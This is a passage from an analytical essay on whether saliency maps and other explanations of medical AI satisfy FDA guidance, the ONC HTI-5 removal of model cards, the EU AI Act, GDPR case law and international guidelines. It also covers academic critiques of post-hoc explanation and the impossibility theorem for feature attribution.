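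This passage does not prescribe an explanation algorithm, so developers do not have to calculate attributions. Most of the recommended information is the same for every patient. A doctor could read all of it and learn that the model performed well in a population like their own, but still not know why it recommended a biopsy for a particular patient.

The FDA considers it helpful for clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, and it gives three examples of software that satisfies the criterion. The first suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease, describes how the patient's data match the criteria in practice guidelines, and reports whether any expected data were missing from the record. The second ranks cancer drugs by the outcomes in a database of clinical studies, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and makes the full study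 reports available. The third suggests follow-up for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease based on their age and daily step count, and shows how the patient compares with people of similar age and disease severity.

A clinician can check each of these with ordinary professional knowledge, by reading the guideline or studies, or by looking at the comparison group. There is no such document to read for a neural network trained on thousands of records. The FDA does not rule out such models, since it names machine learning among the possible methods, but none of the three examples clearly involves one.

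The FDA also describes a trained algorithm that fails. The software uses a patient's medical record, including the latest mammography report, to list options for follow-up after an annual mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling gives the purpose, the users, the patient population and the outputs, and the decision is not urgent. The software is nevertheless a device, for three reasons:

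- The clinician cannot tell which information from the record or the radiologist's report the software considers.
- The clinician does not learn whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.
- The clinician has no way to understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

The FDA comes close to asking for attributions when it counts the missing key variables as a deficiency. A developer with a short scoring rule could print its variables. For an opaque model, the obvious solution is a list from a method such as SHAP, but the guidance contains no test of whether such a list is faithful. In Rahman's interviews, two methods gave different lists of factors for the same alert, and the guidance would not help a developer choose between them. A plausible list might satisfy a reviewer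 even if it had little to do with the model's calculation. It is also unclear how much the key variables matter on their own, because the FDA bases its conclusion on all three deficiencies together.

### Why a heatmap cannot earn the exemption

Software that analyzes a medical image is a device, regardless of any explanation that comes with it. The FDA defines medical images broadly to include X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans, and pictures taken for pathology or dermatology. An ordinary photograph also counts if software analyzes it for a medical purpose.

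The guidance illustrates the limit of FDA oversight with two examples. The FDA does not oversee software that uses a radiologist's own findings to draft a summary for the report and add a specific diagnostic recommendation from clinical guidelines, which a health professional should review, revise and finalize. If the software also analyzes the image to generate the findings or make measurements, it is a device under FDA oversight.

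Suppose a chest scan shows a lung nodule. If the radiologist measures the nodule and enters "8 mm", software can look up what the guidelines recommend for that size. If the software measures the nodule itself, it is a device, even if it arrives at 8 mm and gives the same advice. Adding a perfectly faithful heatmap might help the radiologist review the recommendation, but the software would still be a device, because it would still analyze an image and software must meet all four criteria to avoid being a device.

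The same applies to programs that mark findings on chest X-rays, such as Lunit INSIGHT CXR and hChestXR. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects and highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses how severe the disease is. Software that ranks possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks is also a device, even though it gives the doctor several options instead of one answer.

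Congress drew this line by type of input, not by how easily a clinician can check the result. A radiologist can look at the same film the software analyzed, and may be better able to dispute its result than a family doctor is to dispute a risk score. The FDA's justification in the guidance is mostly that it has regulated such products as devices for many years.

Exempt software can still use the results of image software. The FDA treats a radiologist's report as medical information, along with summaries such as "twelve CAD annotations are present" (CAD is computer-aided detection). A program that uses this information to suggest follow-up could qualify for the exemption. Its user could review how the finding led to the advice, but not necessarily how the image software arrived at the finding.

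### Urgent decisions and automation bias

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails the independent review requirement. The FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the recommendation, however well the developer documents it. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it uses only information from the medical record.

This reasoning rests partly on automation bias, which the FDA says can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency expects the bias to increase in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. It also considers how much of the task the software automates. It cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings in support. The argument is plausible, but the guidance cites no trial with clinicians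 to support it.

The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives a single answer, which it had earlier linked to this bias. Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction still does not count as merely supporting a recommendation. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

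The table shows how small changes to such software bring it back under FDA oversight. The guidance does not state a reason for every pair, so the last column is partly an interpretation.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees it as a device | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
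| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose a bacterial infection | Type of input |
| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, other illnesses and the patient's preferences | Also analyzes PET scans of the patient | Type of input |

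In another of the FDA's examples, software uses a radiologist's findings and other information to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. The software doesn't analyse the scan itself, but it is still a device because the decision is specific and urgent.

Several tools that researchers have shown or described to clinicians, such as the cardiac arrest warning in Toronto and Rahman's prototype, would probably count as devices for the same reason. A list of important features may well be useful, but it would not exempt the software from regulation.

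### What the FDA asks of devices

The guidance on decision support does not set out the requirements for software that is a device. The agency addressed transparency for such software in June 2024, when it published a set of guiding principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The three regulators want developers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached a result. The words "when available" allow for models whose logic nobody can describe. The principles are not binding and do not prescribe a particular explanation method.

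In January 2025 the FDA followed with a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It described what developers should submit when they apply for authorization and what information they should give users in the labelling, including the model's inputs and outputs, development data, performance and known limitations. It also included a sample model card, which is a short standardized summary of a model. The FDA invited comments on the draft, which was not yet for implementation.

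Like the recommendations for exempt software, both documents emphasize what a device is for, how developers built it and how well it works. A developer can report all of that without producing a heatmap. Good validation results on similar patients may be more useful to a radiologist than a heatmap that may not reflect how the model decided, but they do not show whether the model relied on a shortcut in a particular film.

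### Model cards in health records

ONC went further than the FDA by making model cards compulsory for certified health records, in a rule called HTI-1 that it published in January 2024. The requirement applied to predictive tools that developers supply with the record, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of American hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

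Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes what the rule demanded. Since January 2025, developers have had to make 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool available to its users. These include:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patient population
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how its developers validated it and how well it performs
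- how they will maintain and monitor it.

Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. A separate set of attributes covers advice that comes from research or guidelines. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires the software to support a bibliographic citation for such advice and the name of the advice's developer.

A model card describes a tool as a whole, so a nurse could not use it to find out why one patient's readmission score is 80 and another's is 30. It is mainly useful for learning when a model is likely to fail. For example, a hospital could learn from the card that the score is based on data from older patients and may not suit a maternity ward.

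ONC proposed to abolish the model card requirement less than a year after it took effect. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the agency published the proposed rule, HTI-5, on 29 December 2025 and accepted public comments until 27 February 2026. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. ONC justified dropping the model cards by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

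ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and dropped many of the planned cuts. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 intact. It still removed the model card requirements, so developers will no longer have to display source attributes for predictive tools or keep them up to date. Federal certification will also stop covering developers' risk management for these tools, including checks for model drift, a change in performance as patients or practices change.

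Nonalgorithmic summarizes ONC's three main reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

If model cards are meant for clinicians, their low use at the bedside is a fair objection. It also suggests caution about surveys in which clinicians request this kind of information, since ticking a box is easier than opening a model card during a busy shift. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed the removal, though, and some pointed out that the main readers are the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Such a team might consult a model card once, before the hospital installs the software, and its decision would then affect every patient, a benefit that would be missed by counting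 how often clinicians open the card.

The argument from cost is hard to assess. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but these figures cover the whole rule and don't show what the model cards cost. ONC also predicts in the text of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give health care providers more choice. A hospital can benefit from that choice only if it can compare the tools, which is harder without standardized information.

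Leaving safety to the FDA works for software that is a device, as a sepsis alarm is under the FDA's guidance. But many decision support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review, and Nonalgorithmic concludes that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum for these tools. That slightly overstates the gap, because a developer who relies on the Cures Act exemption must still enable clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation. The information that the FDA recommends for this purpose overlaps with the source attributes on intended use, data and validation, but it does not include who paid for the tool or how the developer will monitor it after installation.

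The removal will take effect on 28 December 2026, and a few provisions of HTI-5 will follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews major federal rules for Congress. From then on, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them itself. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the attributes into purchase contracts, require them again with every model update, and monitor the tool's performance.

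## What European law and international guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, sets rules for AI across the economy. It adds duties on transparency and human oversight to medical software that European device law already regulates, whereas the FDA exempts some software from device regulation if a clinician can review its advice. European device law consists of two regulations from 2017, the Medical Devices Regulation and a companion for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.

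The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, describes two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the laws in the Act's Annex I, which include the device regulations, or it can have a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment and critical infrastructure.

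Most medical AI takes the Annex I route. The main guide to this route is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, which represent the member states. Under this guidance, a device is high-risk if a notified body, an independent organization that certifies products, has to assess it (MDCG, 2025). That includes every device in class IIa or above, but few in class I, the lowest risk class. A tool that a hospital builds for its own use generally needs no such assessment, so a radiology department could train its own pneumonia classifier without the duties that apply to a company selling a similar one.

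### Interpreting the output

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the person or organization that uses the system under its own authority, usually the hospital rather than the radiologist. MDCG warns against equating the deployer with the "user" in device law, who is the person operating the device.

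Developers must also supply instructions for use, which cover many of the same topics as the FDA's recommendations and the American model cards. In addition, they must describe risks to fundamental rights and the measures for human oversight, including any technical aids for interpreting the output.

Two further items deal with explanation more directly. The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and they must help deployers interpret that output. Both apply only "where applicable", so a developer whose product has no explanation function would have nothing to describe under the first.

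The general duty has no such condition, and its effect depends on what "interpret" means. A hospital can interpret a pneumonia score of 87 by knowing how many patients with that score turn out to have pneumonia, and for which patients the score is unreliable. It might also want to know why this particular film scored 87. Article 13 does not define "interpret", but it lists explaining an output and interpreting it separately, which suggests that lawmakers saw a difference. On that reading, good validation data and clear instructions could satisfy the duty without any explanation of the individual score.

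### Human oversight and automation bias

*Article 14*, in the same European Commission edition, concerns the people who oversee a system in use, who in radiology would typically be the doctors reading the images. The developer must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

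A saliency map is an obvious candidate for such a tool, but the wording does not require developers to provide one or include a test of whether a tool is faithful. The word "correctly" may still matter, because a heatmap that leads doctors to believe a model relied on the lung when it relied on a hospital's marker arguably makes a correct interpretation harder. The developer might do better to leave out such a heatmap.

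Article 14 also names automation bias, which American law on decision support leaves to the FDA's guidance. The people overseeing a system must be able to "remain aware" of this bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions, as most diagnostic software does. A developer could try to meet this modest requirement with a warning in the manual, and Article 14 does not require a trial that measures how often doctors follow wrong outputs. If a convincing heatmap makes doctors less critical, providing it to help them interpret outputs could also work against the requirement on automation bias.

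### How the guidance applies these duties to devices

MDCG 2025-6 puts the duties more strongly than the Act. It describes transparency and explainability as "binding obligations" for high-risk medical devices and expects manufacturers to use safeguards, interpretation tools and user interfaces to ensure that deployers can understand the AI's logic, limitations and behaviour. But the guidance is not itself binding, and its expectation that deployers can understand the logic goes further than the conditional items in Article 13.

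The guidance does not name saliency maps, feature lists or any other explanation method, and it gives no advice on choosing between a post-hoc explanation and an inherently interpretable model. It says manufacturers must validate transparency and human oversight along with accuracy, but it lets them choose how. It also sets no threshold for a notified body to accept or reject a heatmap as evidence of transparency.

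The MDCG guidance is more specific about oversight. It treats oversight as a way of controlling risk and applies the order of priority from device law. Manufacturers should first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally provide information about the risks that remain. A printed warning about automation bias therefore ranks last. A design in which the radiologist gives an opinion before seeing the model's score might rank higher, although the guidance does not discuss that example.

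More human control can make a device less safe. MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical device, whose software should not let a person intervene during a critical part of an operation if this would put the patient at risk.

MDCG also expects manufacturers to advise on training, so that overseers understand how to interpret the output. The Act separately requires developers and deployers to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Lawmakers softened that requirement in 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), employers must take measures to develop this knowledge but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could therefore offer a course on heatmaps without checking whether its radiologists can tell a map of the model's behaviour from a map of the disease.

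### When the duties start

Medical devices will have to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives this date, along with 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Both dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The regulation justifies the changes partly by delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

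Many existing devices may be exempt from the requirements for longer. MDCG assumed that a device already on the market when the rules start would need to comply only after a significant change to its design. It was using the old start date, but the same reasoning would now exempt devices sold before August 2028. The exemption applies to each individual unit, so units first sold after that date would have to comply.

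The European Commission had wanted a much looser link between the Act and medical devices. Manufacturers had complained of having to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the device regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly, though the Commission could have restored some of them through later legislation. In *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, written for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Palmieri and Nolte objected that clinicians would have to rely on ordinary device instructions, which tend to include little about algorithmic uncertainty, automation bias or model drift.

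Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the move in an agreement of 7 May 2026, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*. Medical devices remain in Section A and fully within the Act's scope. As a compromise, the Commission can limit particular requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties for devices begin.

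Such a limit would be hard to justify for Article 14 under current device law. MDCG observes that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and automation bias is one of those risks. The case for limiting parts of Article 13 might be stronger, because device law includes general duties to provide instructions.

The Commission also proposed a wider revision of the device regulations in December 2025, which was still under way in early December 2026. Parliament's public health committee had approved a version that largely kept the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

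This revision could affect explanation requirements even if devices stay in Section A. The Commission proposed putting medical software in class I by default, with higher classes for listed situations. Most class I devices need no notified body, so software moved down to class I would generally stop being high-risk, and Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to it. Gleiss Lutz doubts that much software would move, because the exceptions are so broad that even use in "non-serious situations" could put a product in class IIa.

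### A patient's right to an explanation

Articles 13 and 14 serve hospitals and the staff who oversee a system. The Act's right for affected people is in *Article 86*, also in the European Commission's edition. A person can ask the deployer for an explanation if all of the following are true:

- the deployer made a decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output
- Annex III lists the system, other than under its point on critical infrastructure
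- the decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights
- no other EU law already provides the right.

The second condition excludes most medical devices. A program that reads chest X-rays is high-risk because of Annex I, and diagnosis is not one of the uses in Annex III. A patient whose radiologist relied on the program would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86, however serious the consequences. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) overlooks the restriction to Annex III and so is too broad in describing the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations.

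Annex III does list some health-related systems, including tools for triaging patients in emergencies, assessing eligibility for public healthcare services, and pricing health insurance. An emergency triage tool may also be a medical device, and then it falls under both annexes. MDCG considers that Annex I alone should prevail in such cases, but it was answering a question about which assessment procedure a manufacturer should follow. The 2026 amendments also settle only the procedure. The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on whether Annex III lists the system, so the better reading is that a triage patient keeps that right, though no court has yet decided the question.

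Where the right applies, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A triage patient might be told that the software assigned a low priority, that a nurse reviewed and accepted it, and that the main reasons were normal blood pressure and the absence of chest pain. The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A general description of the software would not be enough for that, because the patient could dispute the blood pressure reading only after learning that it had mattered.

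### Data protection law and the doctor's decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved in such a decision. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act matters only when the GDPR does not already give a person the right to an explanation.

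The EU Court of Justice clarified what this information must contain in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer failed an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

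The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which suits a credit score because a customer can understand that a higher income would have led to approval. It is harder to apply to a chest X-ray, where the input is pixels. A patient would learn little from hearing that a slightly darker patch in the lower right lung would have reduced the score.

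A company also cannot refuse an explanation merely by calling its algorithm a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's right of access. A hospital that bought an opaque product could face the same procedure if it used the product for fully automated decisions.

In most of medicine, however, a clinician makes the final decision, so the decision does not rest solely on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that human oversight, though meant to protect patients, can weaken their claim to an explanation. Hospitals also have a reason to keep a clinician involved, because the GDPR allows fully automated decisions based on health data only under narrow conditions, such as the patient's explicit consent.

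The rule may apply even when a clinician signs off on the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the court held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, if a hospital almost always discharged patients whose risk score fell below a fixed value, the score might count as the decision even though a doctor signed the form. The rule is less likely to apply if a radiologist reads the film independently and sometimes disagrees with the software. Both rulings concerned credit, so it is uncertain how far they apply to medicine.

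These rules leave a gap for ordinary diagnostic software. If a doctor makes a real decision with the help of an image classifier, the GDPR's right to an explanation generally does not apply because a person decided, and Article 86 does not apply because the classifier is not in Annex III. Under national rules on informing patients, patients can still ask their doctor for the reasons for a diagnosis or treatment, but the doctor may not know how the model produced its output.

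### FUTURE-AI and the World Health Organization

International guidance has no legal force of its own, but it can be more specific about what makes an explanation useful. FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline by 117 experts from 50 countries, published in the *BMJ* in 2025, makes 30 recommendations under six principles. One of these principles is explainability, which it defines as a tool providing clinically meaningful information about the logic behind its decisions.

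FUTURE-AI asks developers to establish with a tool's intended users whether it needs explanations, and then to agree on their purpose, a suitable method and the likely limitations. For instance, emergency doctors might want to know which measurements raised a patient's predicted risk, while a hospital's safety team might prefer an overview of how the model behaves across many patients. Developers should then evaluate whether the explanations are correct and how they affect users. The guideline separates faithfulness from usefulness more clearly than the AI Act does, and it treats overreliance on the model as a possible effect of the explanation.

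One of the six principles in the World Health Organization (WHO) report *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) covers transparency, explainability and intelligibility. Transparency means publishing or documenting enough information about a technology, before its design and use, to allow public discussion. Explainability means explaining the technology as far as possible and in a way that suits the recipient's capacity to understand, so a developer, a nurse and a patient may need different explanations of the same model.

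WHO's phrase "as far as possible" allows for opaque models, and the guidance acknowledges a possible trade-off between explainability and accuracy. It also calls for rigorous testing in the settings where people will use the technology. Like FUTURE-AI, it does not require any particular type of explanation.

### What a saliency map supplies

Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose software marks a lung nodule on a CT scan, reports an 87 percent probability of cancer, and shows a heatmap of the areas it supposedly focused on. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer. The table compares what each text requires or recommends with what the heatmap could contribute, leaving aside whether the text applies to this patient.

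| Text | What it asks for | What the heatmap contributes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Enough transparency for the hospital to interpret and use the output | A location, but no information about accuracy, limits or suitable patients |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers who interpret the output correctly, know about automation bias and can override the system | A possible aid to interpretation, which could reduce or increase the bias |
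| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Little, because the map does not cover the doctor's part in the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An intelligible account of how the system actually used the person's data | A partial answer if the map is faithful, and a misleading one if it is not |
| FUTURE-AI | An explanation that meets users' needs and passes tests of correctness and effect | A candidate for those tests |
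| WHO | An explanation that suits the recipient | A picture that is easy to view but that a patient may misread |

A heatmap does not fully meet any of these demands. The highlighted area might help the radiologist check that the software scored the right nodule if the scan contains several. It would not show the patient which features of the nodule suggested cancer, how often the software is wrong when it gives a score of 87 percent, or what the options are. Ankolekar recommends that explanations for patients cover the system's confidence in practical terms, its relevant limitations and the alternatives, none of which requires a heatmap.

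An unfaithful map would also matter more under some of these texts than others. A product with sound instructions could satisfy Article 13 without a map. The Court of Justice set a stricter standard by requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", which a plausible picture unrelated to the model's calculation could not meet. But that standard covers automated decisions, and a radiologist's diagnosis is usually not one.

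## Arguments and theorems about explaining a model after training

A post-hoc explanation could meet the Court of Justice's standard only if it showed how the model reached its output. In three well-known critiques, researchers doubt that current methods can do this reliably, but they recommend different alternatives. Rudin recommends inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, 2021) would accept an opaque model that has done well in rigorous tests. So would Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who set out their case in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021).

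### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin's argument has five steps:

1. An explanation that matched the model's calculation everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. Users cannot tell which inputs those are, so they cannot fully trust the explanation or the model.
4. An interpretable model of similar accuracy is usually possible.
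5. High-stakes decisions should therefore rely on interpretable models.

If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that these errors tend to occur near the decision boundary, where the output changes from one answer to another. A doctor would most want an explanation in those cases.

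Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly can give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced the same scores without using race.

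The second step of Rudin's argument is the weakest, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. Suppose a pneumonia score drops from 87 to 30 when a developer covers the marker in the corner of the film. The statement that covering the marker lowers this score by 57 points is true, although it describes only a tiny part of the model. Rudin's argument works best against surrogates, which are simple models meant to imitate an opaque one, such as the linear model in LIME. Rudin's objection to narrower explanations is different: they leave out too much, as with the heatmaps that look the same for a husky and a flute.

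The fourth step rests partly on what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, all the models that predict about equally well on the same data. A finite dataset rarely determines one best model, so the set is often large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. Rudin offers this as an unproven theory. The supporting examples mostly use structured data. In one, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Medical images are harder because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so developers have to check for each task whether an interpretable model is accurate enough.

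Rudin proposes that regulators ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. People who reject the rest of the argument could still support this requirement, since it would show hospitals how much accuracy they gain by giving up interpretability.

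Interpretable models have drawbacks too. Rudin concedes that they take more expertise and computation to build. They can also be harder to read than they look. Decision trees, for example, reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, and *No silver bullet* (2023) shows that the path through a tree can include many irrelevant answers. The path to a pneumonia prediction might include "over 65", "fever" and "low oxygen", even though the tree also predicts pneumonia for younger patients with fever and low oxygen. A doctor reading that path would wrongly conclude that age mattered.

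The proposed solution is to compute a set of facts that guarantees the prediction but no longer would if any were removed. Software can do this quickly for decision trees. This also counts against Rudin's second step, because the explanation is computed after training and is exactly right without reproducing the whole tree.

These drawbacks do not necessarily outweigh the benefits. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) considers a model's opacity a problem if it makes it harder to ensure that the model works on new patients or that doctors and software make good decisions together. Grote compares post-hoc explanation, trust based on reliable performance, and interpretability by design, and finds the last most promising.

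### Ersatz understanding

Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations make doctors feel they understand a model better while teaching them little about how it works, an effect they call "ersatz understanding". They describe a post-hoc explanation as the work of a second algorithm, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs. The reasons it gives need not be the opaque model's actual reasons, or have any causal connection with them.

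Babic and colleagues consider explaining a model after training worse than admitting ignorance, because the explanation can make doctors overconfident and because people tend to turn scattered facts into a neat but misleading story. These explanations can also change sharply when only a few pixels change. After a medical error, they may make it harder to find out what went wrong. Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should not require explanations before a device can go on sale.

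Their description of a second algorithm that imitates the model fits LIME well, but not occlusion, input gradients or Grad-CAM. Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how much this lowers the real model's score, which is a causal effect. Input gradients and Grad-CAM use numbers from inside the network. These three methods can still mislead for other reasons. Only trials with clinicians can show how often overconfidence occurs.

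Babic and colleagues also worry that a strict requirement would exclude accurate models that are hard to explain, especially for images and genetic data. They make an exception for rationing, such as when software decides which kidney patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. Fairness then requires clear rules in advance, they argue, and they would accept a less accurate model to get them.

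Instead of explanations, they recommend more clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices, and software that lets users change the inputs and see how the output responds. Such software comes close to being a post-hoc explanation itself, because a doctor who enters a higher blood pressure and watches the risk score rise is learning about a trained model from its behaviour. But the doctor sees the model's real output for each change, rather than the output of a second model that imitates it.

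### Where the model looked, but not why

Ghassemi and colleagues confine their argument to decisions about individual patients. Applied to heatmaps, it has four steps:

1. A heatmap marks a region but does not show which feature of the region mattered.
2. The reader fills this gap with a favourable guess, assuming that the model used the feature a doctor would have used.
3. The map is therefore reassuring even when the model's reason was a bad one.
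4. Validation checks more directly whether the model is accurate and fair, so it serves patients better.

A red patch over the lower right lung on a saliency map might mean that the network responded to the haze of pneumonia, the edge of a rib, or something that has no name, such as a certain texture of pixels in one part of an X-ray (Ploug and Holm, 2025, *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*). Even a perfectly faithful map would not show which of these mattered, so better saliency methods would not remove the problem.

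The second step is a claim about psychology. In Rahman's interviews, intensive-care clinicians tended to prefer whichever explanation matched their own view, which is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. A sceptical radiologist might guess unfavourably, and an obviously misplaced patch could make anyone suspicious. The argument is therefore strongest when the patch is somewhere medically sensible.

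Ghassemi and colleagues call for both internal and external validation. Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the same source as its training data, and external validation uses patients from elsewhere. Both can measure how often the model is right, which a heatmap can't do. But a good average result can hide a shortcut that exists in every hospital. A classifier that detects chest tubes instead of pneumothorax could do well on films from many hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Validation would expose this only if someone reported the results for patients without tubes separately.

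### The impossibility theorem

Doctors and developers often want to know how a model's output would change if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that some of the most popular attribution methods cannot reliably show this.

A model with a single feature $x$ is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the patient's value 1. Integrated gradients and SHAP both have the property of completeness, so the single feature receives the whole difference between the patient's output and the baseline output. Now compare two models, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$:

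| $x$ | $f(x)$ | $g(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 (patient) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient, so $x$ receives an attribution of 1 in each model. Yet a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$. If the output is a risk score, a doctor who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether a slightly higher value of $x$ would raise or lower the score. The ordinary gradient at the patient's value distinguishes the models, since it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$.

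An attribution of zero can be just as misleading. The model $h(x) = \max(x, 1-x)$ outputs 1 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so $x$ gets an attribution of zero. But near the patient's value, $h$ is identical to $f$, and its output rises with $x$. Many medical risks have a similar shape. For example, very low and very high blood potassium are both dangerous, so comparing one extreme with the other could make potassium look irrelevant.

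The theorem extends this to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who has to choose between two descriptions of how the output behaves when one feature changes within a small range around the patient's value. The descriptions might be "the output rises" and "the output falls". The user sees the attribution but cannot run the model. The theorem makes four assumptions:

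- The attribution method is complete.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range.
- The possible models include some that follow either description within the range and are made up of simple linear pieces outside it.

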